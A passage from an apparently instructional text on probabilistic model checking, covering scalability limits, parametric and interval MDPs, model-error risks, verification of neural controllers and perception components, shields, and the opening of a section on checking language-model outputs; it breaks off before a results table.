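Parallel computing raises the limit only slightly. A 9.1-fold speed-up lets a tool explore about nine times as many states in the same time. That is enough for three more state machines in the satellite model, but not for one more component with ten states. Graphics processors can update thousands of states at once during value iteration, but the model must fit in the card's memory. They also benefit less from Gauss–Seidel updates, where each new value may depend on the one before it.

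### Why the number of states is a poor guide

In the test of long-run averages, Storm took 42 seconds for a model with 119,305 states but only 1.3 seconds for a wireless network model with 284,446. One reason for such differences is loops. For example, a game might require the player to toss 20 heads in a row and start again after every tail. The model has only 21 states and no probability below 1/2, but the game takes 2,097,150 tosses on average, so value iteration needs millions of rounds. Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a family of similarly small MDPs for which every floating-point linear programming solver in their study returned a wrong result.

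Rare transitions have the same effect, even without long loops. The machine in the earlier example, which very rarely finishes or breaks down, has only three states but needs millions of rounds.

The number of choices also matters. If ten components each choose between two actions at the same moment, every state has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of actions. A model with 10,000 states then has over ten million choices, and the tool has to evaluate each of them in every round.

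For decision diagrams, the structure of the model can matter more than its size. When the satellite's machines exchanged messages without queues, the number of states grew more slowly than without messages, because some combinations became impossible. But PRISM and NuSMV ran out of time much earlier, apparently because the interactions made the diagrams larger.

A user with a new model can start with small versions of it and measure how time and memory use grow with size. These measurements also help in choosing an algorithm, but Hartmanns and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how to build a smaller version that reliably represents the full model.

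## What if the model's probabilities or structure are wrong?

A model checker's answer holds only for the model, and a small mismatch between the model and the real system can change the answer substantially. Suppose a modeled machine fails with probability 0.0001 per step and has to run for 10,000 steps. The probability that it fails at some point is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. If the real machine's failure probability is 0.0002 per step, the correct answer is 86%.

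The best policy can change too. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* warns that optimal policies are usually very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. For example, suppose the robot carries parcels down the corridor all day, and a technician now needs 30 minutes to put it back after a crash. If a fast attempt crashes with probability 0.05, going fast delivers 19.2 parcels an hour and going slow delivers 18. If the true probability is 0.06, going fast delivers 16.9, so the robot should have gone slow.

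### Leaving a probability open

A parametric model has symbols in place of some probabilities. Let c be the probability that a fast attempt crashes, with the probability of returning to the start still 0.15. Replacing 0.05 with c in the earlier equation gives a crash probability of c/0.85 for a robot that always goes fast. If c is 0.07 instead of 0.05, that crash probability rises from 0.059 to 0.082.

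Users ask three main kinds of question about such models:

| Query | Corridor example | Usual method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| feasibility | find a c for which the crash probability is below 0.05 (0.04 works) | guess values and check each guess | many parameters |
| verification over a region | prove that it is below 0.08 for every c from 0.04 to 0.06 | bound the result for the whole region, and split the region if the bound is too loose | the number of smaller regions |
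| solution function | c/0.85 | solve the equations with symbols | the length of the formula |

Feasibility is the easiest problem because it requires finding only one set of parameter values that works. Sampling and gradient descent are fastest when there are few parameters, and convex optimisation does better when there are many. Verification has to cover every value, and with ten parameters, halving each range once already produces 1,024 regions. The 2023 report describes verification algorithms as lagging severely in scalability. Solution functions become impractical even sooner. Volk and colleagues found that the formula for the small Orchard game, with 90 states, is already very large. The problem is worse in an MDP because each policy has its own formula.

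In a feasibility result for an MDP, the policy may depend on the parameter values, so it may be useless to a robot that doesn't know them. Finding a single policy that works for all values was still an open challenge in 2023.

Parameter lifting is a standard method for verifying regions of parameter values. Suppose a robot needs an elevator to be upstairs when it sets out and downstairs when it returns, and gives up if the elevator isn't there. If the elevator is upstairs with probability p at any time, the robot succeeds with probability p(1 − p). For p between 0.4 and 0.6, this is between 0.24 and 0.25. Parameter lifting simplifies the problem by letting p take a different value at each visit, which gives bounds of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. These bounds are correct but loose. Splitting the range of p in half tightens them to 0.20 and 0.30, and splitting it into quarters gives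 0.22 and 0.275.

According to RWTH Aachen's *Paper at ATVA 2026*, a refined version from 2025 gives tighter bounds and speeds up verification, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Storm offers five modes for parametric models, including feasibility and verification, but two of them are more experimental.

### Ranges instead of numbers

Often the user knows only a range for each transition probability, and an interval MDP uses these ranges in place of exact values. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) treat it as one type of robust MDP, a model with a set of possible transition probabilities. The analysis is a game between the policy and an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks the probabilities from that set.

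Robust value iteration adds nature's choice to the usual update. For the success probability that a policy can guarantee, the rule is

x(s) = max over actions a of min over allowed distributions p of Σ p(s′) · x(s′).

For the worst-case crash probability, the robot's action and nature's choice of probability both maximize the chance of a crash. With c between 0.04 and 0.06 in the corridor, nature picks 0.06 in every round, and the values rise from 0.06 to 0.069, then 0.07035, approaching 0.06/0.85, or about 0.071. If the robot always goes fast and nature picks 0.04 instead, the result is 0.04/0.85, or about 0.047.

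When several probabilities are uncertain, they must still add up to 1. Suppose a fast attempt crashes with probability 0.04 to 0.06, returns to the start with probability 0.12 to 0.18 and succeeds with probability 0.76 to 0.84. To find the worst case, the tool begins with the lower limits, which add up to 0.92, and assigns the remaining 0.08 to the successors in order, worst first. It adds 0.02 to the crash state, which reaches its upper limit, and the other 0.06 to the start state. The probability of eventually crashing is then 0.06/(1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.073. This step only requires sorting the successors, so robust value iteration on interval models remains fast.

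A robust policy makes the delivery robot go slow, because that guarantees 18 parcels an hour, while going fast guarantees only 16.9. But if c turns out to be 0.04, going fast would deliver 22 an hour.

Analyses normally let the uncertain probabilities vary independently for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. Without it, even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient in all cases. The assumption makes the bounds cautious for the same reason as in the lift example. Volk and colleagues allowed each face of the Orchard die a probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. The players' best chance of winning fell from 0.6314 to 0.4315 in the worst case and rose to 0.7961 in the best. These bounds let the die's bias change with the state of the game, for instance to favour cherries once the cherry tree is empty. A real die has the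 same bias throughout, so its worst case is probably less severe.

Nature could also choose a new value of c each time the robot returns to the start, but this would not make the worst case any worse. The bound of 0.071 therefore still holds if c drifts between 0.04 and 0.06 from one attempt to the next.

PRISM's *Uncertain Models* documents interval versions of Markov chains and MDPs, in which the user writes a range in place of a probability. The query `Pmaxmin=? [ F "done" ]` computes the highest success probability that a policy can guarantee, and `Pmaxmax` computes the best case. Storm added interval models and robust value iteration in August 2024 and interval Markov chains in March 2026. In May 2026 it added bounded model checking for interval models, which covers a limited number of steps. Stopping rules can be unsound for these models too. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*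 (2024) reports that two existing tools used an unsound rule, and it provides algorithms with a guaranteed one.

### Learning the ranges from data

Ranges often come from counts. If a robot crashes 90 times in 1,800 fast attempts, the estimate for c is 0.05, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.06.

In a larger model, all the intervals have to be right at once, so the standard method divides the permitted error among them. For 95% confidence in a whole model with 10,000 intervals, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. The chance that any of them is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities, so the interval model contains the true model with probability at least 95%.

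This stricter confidence level raises the number of observations needed for an interval of 0.04 to 0.06 from 1,800 to about 9,900. The number of actions to observe has a larger effect. If each action has three outcomes, 10,000 probabilities belong to about 3,300 actions, which need around 33 million observations in total. Some states may also be hard to reach, and for an action that the robot has never tried, each outcome has a range of 0 to 1.

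Suilen and colleagues point out that estimation errors can accumulate along a run. Suppose an engineer wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of missions fail for the machine with 10,000 steps. The failure probability per step must then be below about one in a million, and showing this takes about three million steps without a failure. That is 300 successful missions, which would be enough to show the same thing without a model. A model reduces the data needed only if it adds knowledge, for example that the same component occurs in many places or that two components fail independently.

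### Using what is known about the structure

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses known connections between probabilities. In one of its models, a controller communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable satellite channels. Each channel's reliability is unknown, but the modeller knows how much each one contributes at every position.

Suppose only the first channel matters at one position, and the data give a range of 0.88 to 0.92 for the success probability there. At another position, only the second channel matters, and the range is 0.70 to 0.80. If both channels contribute equally at a third position, the success probability there must lie between 0.79 and 0.86, even if the rover has never been there. Learning a separate interval for each transition would leave the range there at 0 to 1.

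The researchers simulated 100,000 runs of each model and computed bounds on the value of the best policy, with 99.9% confidence. For the smallest version of three models, the bounds were:

| Model | States | Separate intervals | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover (probability) | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| aircraft (probability) | 5,463 | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
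| betting game (expected reward) | 13,500 | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |

The separate intervals already pooled the data from transitions with identical formulas, so the comparison is fair. For the rover, the better bounds took 115 seconds to compute and the separate intervals took 92. A still more precise variant timed out after two hours on every version of the rover model. The software extends PRISM, and it is not among the main changes listed for PRISM 4.11, released in October 2026.

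*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) uses independence between components to learn models from fewer runs. For example, if a machine's chance of breaking depends only on itself and its neighbours, the tool can learn each machine's behaviour separately. In a model of aircraft collision avoidance, 60,000 runs were enough for a guarantee that took a million runs without using this independence.

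The tool then has to multiply the ranges, which can introduce impossible combinations. Suppose one event has probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and an independent one has probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability that both occur is at most 0.18, reached only when p = 0.6 and q = 0.3. The probability that only the first occurs is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. But if the tool just multiplies the limits, it also allows that probability to be 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 while the probability of both is 0.18.

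PRISM's modelling language combines intervals in this simple way, which made the results for seven models between 8% and 36% too cautious. Schnitzer and colleagues removed this excess caution by adding linear constraints. For example, (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) can't be negative, so pq must be at least 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02. Their method took 44 seconds on the aircraft model, while an exact calculation took 42 minutes.

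In both papers, the data came from simulated models with exactly the structure the method assumes. The experiments therefore show how much data a correct assumption saves, but not what happens when it is false.

### Errors that no interval covers

The corridor model contains no crash after a slow attempt, so the lowest crash probability is 0 whatever the listed probabilities are. A missing transition can make this answer wrong. If one slow attempt in a thousand crashes, a robot that always goes slow crashes with probability 0.001/0.9 ≈ 0.0011. A thousand slow attempts without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash probability per attempt is below 0.003.

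The modeller can add a crash transition with a probability range of 0 to 0.003, but only after thinking of crashes. A failure state for all unforeseen events offers some protection, but its probability is hard to justify. Even one in a million per step adds about a 1% chance of failure over 10,000 steps.

Hidden memory is harder to notice. In the earlier corridor example, the floor is dry or wet with equal probability. Averaged over both conditions, a first fast attempt has the outcome probabilities in the original table (0.80, 0.15 and 0.05). A modeller who doesn't know about the floor will therefore compute a crash probability of 0.0588. The true value is 0 on a dry floor and 0.125 on a wet one, or 0.0625 on average. The error is small for a single run, but if three robots use the corridor on the same day, the model gives a probability of 0.0588³, or 0.0002, that all three crash. The true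 probability is 0.5 × 0.125³, or about 0.001, which is almost five times as high.

More data does not solve this problem, because the statistical formula assumes that c is the same in every attempt. As data accumulates, the interval for c shrinks around 0.05 until it excludes both the dry floor's 0 and the wet floor's 0.10. If the modeller suspects that the floor matters, a better choice is a multi-environment MDP, which contains a finite list of possible MDPs, one of which applies throughout the run.

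Treating dependent failures as independent causes similar errors. Suppose two sensors each fail with probability 0.001 and the system fails only if both do. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of system failure is one in a million. But if 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, the probability is about 51 in a million. Uncertainty of 20% in each sensor's failure probability would raise the independent result only to 1.44 in a million, so intervals on the separate sensors would not reveal the problem. Without any assumption about dependence, the lowest safe upper bound is 0.001. Correlated errors in perception components cause the same problem.

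The environment can also change after the data were collected. Suilen and colleagues describe a drone whose risk depends on the weather. Historical records give a distribution over weather conditions, and sampling from it can bound the probability that the drone flies safely on a random day. That bound applies to days like those in the records, so its stated confidence no longer applies if the climate changes or the operator moves to another region.

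The data sometimes reveal a structural error. Suppose they put the rover's success probability at the third position between 0.60 and 0.70. No pair of channel reliabilities would then fit all three ranges. At the confidence level that Schnitzer and colleagues used, a correct structure would lead to such a contradiction with probability at most 0.1%, so the contradiction is strong evidence against the model. Treating the intervals separately would have hidden it. The test can still miss errors, as in the corridor with the hidden floor, where a single value of c fits the first attempts perfectly.

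### Is a conditional guarantee worth having?

One argument for such guarantees is that they require people to state their assumptions, which others can then dispute or test. A designer who relies on intuition also makes assumptions about how sensors fail, but others can't check them if they aren't written down.

A model also shows which assumptions matter. If r is the probability of returning to the start, the corridor's crash probability is c/(1 − r). Raising c by one percentage point raises this probability by about 1.2 points, while raising r by one point raises it by less than 0.1. The testing budget is therefore better spent on measuring crashes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study of NAND multiplexing, a method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The researchers found a flaw in an earlier analysis by slightly varying the reliability of the parts. In biology, laboratory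 experiments later confirmed model checking results about a signalling pathway in cells. These examples show that model checking can work, but its developers chose them, so they don't show how often it does.

Some assumptions can be checked while the system runs. Wald's sequential test can detect that c has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, but with a 5% error rate it needs about 140 attempts on average, including 14 crashes. It is better to monitor a condition that precedes the failure, for example with a moisture sensor on the floor. Storm has been able to verify monitors since version 1.13.

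Critics can reply that these checks work least well where people most want guarantees. Detecting an increase in a failure rate from one to two in a million takes nearly eight million steps, and people can't monitor a condition that nobody has thought of. A range that reflects the actual uncertainty may also be too wide to be useful. The separate intervals for the rover, for example, guaranteed only that its success probability was at least 0. The objection is even stronger against proposals to verify general AI systems with a model of the world.

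Possible errors in the model matter more when the computed failure probability is very small. Suppose a tool computes a probability of 10^-9, but the engineer thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the model omits something that would make the true value 1%. That possibility alone adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5 to the estimated risk, ten thousand times the computed value. A more precise calculation would barely change this estimate, so the engineer should look for evidence about the possible omission. If the computed probability were 5%, the same doubt would hardly matter.

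## What can be proved about trained controllers and perception components?

The policies considered so far came from a person or from a model checker. Many controllers are instead neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts the network's weights to collect more reward. Training does not guarantee that the network avoids unsafe actions, and a reader can't tell from its thousands of weights what it will do. But a model checker doesn't need to interpret the weights, because once they stop changing the network is a fixed policy, and fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain.

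### Querying the network in every state

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that uses Storm to check trained controllers. The user supplies a trained network and an MDP in the PRISM language. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the network to get an action and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. Storm then checks the resulting Markov chain, called the induced chain. In a small test game, an agent crosses a frozen lake and slips in two moves out of three. The induced chain has 14 states, and the agent falls into the water with probability 0.18 when it follows the trained network.

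Some networks return a probability for each action instead of a single action. The chain then contains the weighted average

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′), summing over the actions a,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network picks a in state s. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses this construction for policies that run on quantum computers.

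The tool evaluates the network exactly rather than approximating it, so the network can have any size or architecture, though larger networks take longer to evaluate. The result assumes that the MDP describes the real environment and that the deployed network has the same weights and receives the same inputs as in the model. Users can train the network in one simulator and verify it on a separately written MDP, and the tool does not check that the two agree.

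The induced chain is smaller than the MDP because it has only one action per state. Gross and colleagues report these results from a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, for a taxi that must not run out of fuel and an agent that must avoid two obstacles on a grid:

| Problem | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 5 s | under 1 s |
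| obstacles, 10 × 10 | 1.08 million | 118.6 million | 1.00 million | 29.3 million | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| obstacles, 11 × 11 | 1.89 million | 212.0 million | 1.77 million | 52.4 million | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| obstacles, 12 × 12 | 3.15 million | 359.8 million | 2.99 million | 89.2 million | 6,619 s | failed |

Storm ran out of memory on the full 10 × 10 MDP but could check the Markov chain induced by the trained policy. Checking the chain instead of the MDP made only two more grid sizes feasible, because the policy still reaches nearly every state. Building the chain takes about three milliseconds per state on the 10 × 10 grid, and the user has to rebuild it after every retraining.

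An exact result about a model can be weak evidence about the real system, as a medical example shows. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) used an MDP that other researchers had built from about 17,000 intensive care records. It has 717 states, nearly all of them clusters of similar patients, and 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses. Storm computed a survival probability of 0.8751 for the best possible policy and 0.633 for the worst. The trained network also achieved 0.8751.

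This match is less impressive than it looks, because Gross had first trained the network to imitate the optimal policy that Storm found. In a more informative second experiment, Gross removed the network's inputs one at a time and recomputed the survival probability. The network relied mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, and much less on the patient's condition. So although the network is provably optimal in the model, there is good reason not to trust it with patients who differ from those in the records, which date from 2001 to 2012. The creators of the benchmark warn against using it to guide treatment.

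### Simulating the network instead

Deep statistical model checking estimates the answer from random simulation runs in which the network makes all the choices. The simulator queries the network only in the states it visits, so memory would not be a problem on the 12 × 12 grid.

Simulation can need more queries than the induced chain when the estimate must be precise. On the 11 × 11 grid, Storm computed an average of 546 steps until a collision. If the time to a collision is roughly exponentially distributed, estimating this average to within 5% at 95% confidence takes about 1,540 runs. That is 840,000 queries, about half as many as the induced chain needed. Estimating it to within 1% takes about 21 million queries, twelve times as many as the chain.

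Simulation can also miss bad decisions in rarely visited states, whereas the induced chain contains every state that the policy can reach.

### Continuous states

The angle and speed of a pendulum can take infinitely many values, so no tool can query the network in each state. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into boxes, each covering a range of values for every variable. They then have to determine which actions the network can choose within a box.

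Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, and a tiny network makes it brake at a distance of d metres if

y = 3 · max(0, 5 − d) − max(0, 9 − d)

is positive. This is the case below 3 metres. For the box from 2 to 3 metres, the first term lies between 6 and 9 and the second between 6 and 7, so y lies between −1 and 3. The true range is 0 to 2. The calculated range is wider because it lets the two terms vary independently, although both depend on the same d. Since it contains both positive and negative numbers, the action is undecided and the tool splits the box. Splitting the range from 2 to 4 metres into quarters gives:

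| Distance in metres | Bounds on y | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | brake |
| 2.5 to 3 | −0.5 to 1.5 | undecided |
| 3 to 3.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | undecided |
| 3.5 to 4 | −2.5 to −0.5 | continue |

The tool keeps splitting the undecided boxes until they are as small as the user wants. Bacci and Parker's bounds are tighter than the ones from this simple calculation, but the principle is the same.

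Next, the tool works out where each box leads. Suppose that continuing brings the robot one metre closer, and that a fault repeats the action with probability 0.2. The box from 3.5 to 4 metres then leads to the box from 2.5 to 3 with probability 0.8, and to the box from 1.5 to 2 with probability 0.2. If anything closer than 1.75 metres counts as a failure, the tool has to treat the whole box from 1.5 to 2 as a failure because part of it is one. The failure probability for this step is therefore at most 0.2 for every start between 3.5 and 4 metres. The true probability is 0 for starts from 3.75 metres upwards, which the tool can establish by splitting the starting box in half.

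Each box becomes a state of an MDP. The nondeterministic choice in each state represents where in the box the robot is, and the model checker resolves these choices to maximize the probability of failure. This maximum is therefore an upper bound on the true failure probability.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum, which has two variables, and on a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four. Each network had three layers of 64 neurons. The analysis reached a horizon of seven steps in both cases, although training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. It took about 50 minutes and 225,000 abstract states for the pendulum, and about 30 minutes and 75,000 states for the cart.

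### How tight are the bounds?

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the method to networks that choose actions at random. Within one box, the probability of braking might range from 0.3 to 0.6, so the abstraction becomes an interval MDP. The tool splits a box until this range is narrower than a chosen limit. It can also use octagons and other shapes, which may fit the network's behaviour better than boxes.

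With a limit of three hours, the longest horizons were 20 steps for a bouncing ball, seven for a car following another car, and six for a pendulum. For the car, the tool bounded the probability of running into the car ahead. These are five of the twelve results, all for the same network:

| Shape | Widest range allowed | Merges contained states | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boxes | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
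| octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| boxes | 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 176 |
| octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |

All five bounds are correct, but an engineer who saw only the first would probably reject a controller that fails at most 3.1% of the time. The true failure probability could be even lower, because the method gives no lower bound. For the bouncing ball with a large range of starting positions, the method gave a bound of 0.63 with boxes, but with octagons it took about the same time and proved that failure was impossible. A high bound may therefore result from the choice of shapes rather than from the controller. Simulation can help distinguish these cases. If thousands of runs produce hardly any failures, the abstraction is worth refining.

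### Certificates instead of a finite model

A certificate proves a bound without a list of abstract states. It is a function V that gives each state a number and satisfies a few conditions. For a robot that always goes fast in the corridor, let V be 0 for "done", 1 for the start and 17 for a crash. After a fast attempt, the average value is

0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 17 = 1,

so V does not rise on average. If the robot crashed with a probability above 1/17, the average value at the end of the run would exceed 1, which is impossible. The crash probability is therefore at most 1/17, which happens to be the exact answer.

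A quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale. The certificates for finite models described earlier use the same idea, but V can also be a formula or a neural network that covers a continuous state space. The bound holds for runs of any length, rather than only up to a horizon of seven steps.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) presents certificates as an alternative to finite abstractions, which tend to be either slow to compute or very large. The difficulty is then finding the certificate V. Usually, a program trains a neural network to represent V on sampled states, uses a solver to search for a state that violates the certificate's conditions, and retrains the network with that state included. Failing to find V proves nothing about the system. Each kind of property also needs its own conditions.

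Checking the conditions is often the bottleneck. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for systems without randomness. A control barrier function marks out a safe region in which some control input can always keep the system. The method bounds the network and its gradient with linear functions, and can check larger networks than exact solvers can. It gives a yes-or-no answer about safety, with no probabilities.

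Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train certificates for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. To prove that a system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 0.95, V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 20 in the unsafe region, and it must fall on average everywhere between. The program divides the state space into cells, bounds V and its average change on each, and penalises the network for every possible violation. Once the penalty is zero, the proof is complete. For one family of test systems, the results were:

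| Variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The best earlier method ran out of memory at three variables. But the cells bring back the exponential growth that certificates were meant to avoid. If a sixth variable increased the time as much as the fifth did, the proof would take more than a month. The same method can train the controller together with its certificate, which took 23 hours for a three-variable model of a tilt-rotor aircraft changing from hovering to forward flight.

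For systems with more variables, Kong and colleagues check the conditions only at random sample points. With a million samples, they handled ten variables in 94 seconds. The check establishes with near certainty that the conditions fail in at most 0.013% of the state space, as measured by the sampling distribution. But if the samples are uniform, that region could be a ten-dimensional cube that spans 41% of every variable's range. Most runs could pass through such a region, and the bound of 0.95 is certain only if the conditions hold there too.

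### Turning perception errors into probabilities

The methods so far assume that the controller knows the state, at least within the limits of its sensors. A robot with a camera has to infer the state from images, often with a second neural network. Nobody can write down the probability of every possible image of a scene such as a wet floor, so engineers treat the camera and the network as one component and measure how often it is wrong in each situation.

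Suppose the corridor floor is dry or wet, as in the earlier example, and a network classifies images of it. A test with 1,000 images of each kind gives this confusion matrix:

| Floor | Classified as dry | Classified as wet |
|---|---|---|
| dry | 900 | 100 |
| wet | 50 | 950 |

The model then contains a random step in which a wet floor appears dry with probability 0.05. If the robot goes fast whenever the floor appears dry, each attempt on a wet floor ends in a crash with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and returns the robot to the start with probability 0.105. Its probability of ever crashing on a wet floor is 0.005/0.895, or about 0.0056, compared with 0.125 for a robot that always goes fast.

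*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and Mangal, 2024) uses such measurements to design the controller. Its method, DeepDECS, starts from a Markov chain with perfect perception, a list of PCTL requirements, the trained network and a representative set of test data. It first runs n additional checks on each input, such as whether the classification stays the same when the image changes slightly. Each of the 2^n combinations of results gets its own confusion matrix. The method then adds the probabilities from these matrices to the Markov chain and searches for controllers that meet the requirements with the best trade-offs.

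The checks help because the controller can slow the robot down when an image fails one. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 wet images pass a check, and the network misreads only 8 of those but 42 of the other 200. If the robot goes fast only when the image passes and the network reads the floor as dry, its crash probability on a wet floor falls from 0.0056 to 0.0009. However, runs on a dry floor take longer. If 760 of the 1,000 dry images pass and are read as dry, the average run takes 1.64 minutes instead of 1.33.

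All these numbers depend on the test images resembling those the robot will see. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to changing environments. When the network is updated, the software measures the network's uncertainty again and synthesises a new controller.

### Errors that persist

The model draws a new perception error at every step, regardless of the previous one. Suppose a vehicle hits a pedestrian if its camera misses that person in three frames in a row. With a miss rate of 5%, the model gives a probability of

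0.05³ = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000. But consecutive frames are nearly identical. If a dark coat against a dark wall causes the first miss, it will probably cause the next two as well. With fully correlated errors, the probability is 0.05, or one in 20, which is 400 times as high. If each miss is followed by another half the time, it is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, still 100 times the model's answer.

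The independence assumption matters much less when a single error is enough to cause harm. In the corridor, a robot that misreads a wet floor in the same way on every attempt crashes with probability 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.00625, close to the 0.0056 for independent errors. Assuming independence can also make the result too pessimistic. For example, the probability of at least one miss in three frames is 0.143 if errors are independent and 0.05 if they are fully correlated. The assumption is most dangerous in designs that rely on repeated observations to correct mistakes, because it makes the repetition look far more effective than it is.

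Engineers can test whether errors are independent if they have recorded whole sequences of frames. In 1,000 recorded encounters, independent errors would produce an average of 0.125 cases in which the camera misses the first three frames. Ten such cases would be overwhelming evidence against independence. Engineers can then make the model track whether the camera missed the previous frame, which at most doubles the number of states. Separate test images, like those behind a confusion matrix, can't provide the probabilities this model needs. With only those images, the only safe upper bound on the probability of missing all three frames is 0.05.

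Lighting and weather are common causes of correlated errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) studies TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network that helps keep aircraft on the taxiway centreline. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half of all journeys take place in the dark, the probability of three wrong estimates in a row is 0.021 in a model with a single average error rate, but 0.049 in a model with separate rates for bright and dark journeys.

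Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate Markov chain for each condition. They summarise each chain by the probability of an error within a fixed number of steps and the states the system may end up in if no error occurs. Combining the summaries gives the error probability for any given sequence of conditions, and further proof rules bound it when the order is unknown. This removes the correlation that comes from known conditions, but within each condition the model still draws every estimate independently, given the aircraft's position and heading. An expert also has to identify the conditions beforehand and collect data for each.

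### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. The network can be arbitrarily complex because the safety argument concerns only the shield. Gross used a shield while training the sepsis network. Whenever the network proposed a dose that was not optimal in the model, the shield substituted one that was. The network then achieved the optimal survival probability of 0.8751 without the shield, but it had earlier been trained on the optimal policy, so it is hard to tell how much the shield contributed.

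To build that shield, Gross had to solve the full MDP. A user who can do that could also deploy the optimal policy directly. Shields are more useful when safety depends on only a small part of the system. A delivery robot may need a large network to plan its routes, while a shield against crashes only has to account for the corridor, the floor and the robot's speed.

A shield can't correct an error in its own inputs. Suppose a network always outputs the fast action, and a shield blocks this whenever the camera classifies the floor as wet. The shield reduces the crash probability on a wet floor from 0.125 to 0.0056, or to 0.00625 if the camera repeats its errors. A better planning network that relied on the same camera would not reduce this probability further, but a separate moisture sensor might.

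## What can be proved about language models and agents?

The corridor robot's controller picks one of two actions, whereas a language model writes text, such as a plan, a command or an answer. It generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model then either takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random.

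### Text generation as a Markov chain

When a language model samples tokens at random, text generation is a Markov chain. Each state is a prefix, the text written so far, and each transition adds one token with the probability the model assigns to it. No prefix recurs, so the chain is a tree. A model checker can therefore work backwards from the ends of the branches in a single pass, which avoids the problems with deciding when to stop an iterative computation.

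Checking every possible text is infeasible, because even a vocabulary of 53 tokens allows about 3 × 10^34 texts of 20 tokens. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) keeps only the more likely branches. Its program drops every token with a probability below 0.5%, abandons a prefix once its total probability falls below 0.0001, and stops at 20 tokens. At most 10,000 prefixes of the same length can each have a probability of 0.0001 or more, so the program expands at most about 200,000 prefixes.

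Suppose a model writes two-step manufacturing plans, and a part must not be polished before it is cast. The first token is "cast" with probability 0.95 or "polish" with probability 0.03, and the remaining 0.02 is spread over tokens below the threshold. The token after "cast" is "mill" with probability 0.90 or "polish" with probability 0.08, and the remaining 0.02 is again spread over tokens below the threshold. The token after "polish" is always "cast".

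| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| right order | 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 |
| wrong order | 0.030 |
| pruned | 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.039 |

Every branch that the program keeps is a real text with its original probability, so the bounds work as they did for STAMINA. Pruned texts count as failures in the lower bound and as successes in the upper bound. The probability of a plan in the right order therefore lies between 0.931 and 0.970. Texts that the program cuts off at 20 tokens count the same way as pruned texts. Prefixes that already break the output format count as failures in both bounds, because no continuation can repair them.

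By the same reasoning, the probability of the wrong order lies between 0.030 and 0.069. If "polish" came first with probability 0.004 instead of 0.03, the program would prune it, and the model checker would return 0 for the wrong order even though such plans would still occur. A positive result proves that a violation can happen, but a result of 0 doesn't rule it out, so the user has to look at the upper bound for that.

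### A planner with a perfect test score

Spieker and colleagues applied the method to a small planning model based on GPT-2, an early language model design. It turns a description of a part into a sequence of manufacturing operations. There are 7,840 possible descriptions, and the model's developers had trained versions of it on between 1% and 70% of them. The requirement is that each sequence starts with exactly one shaping operation, followed by any refining operations and then any finishing ones. These are the results for five versions, averaged over parts that the model had not seen:

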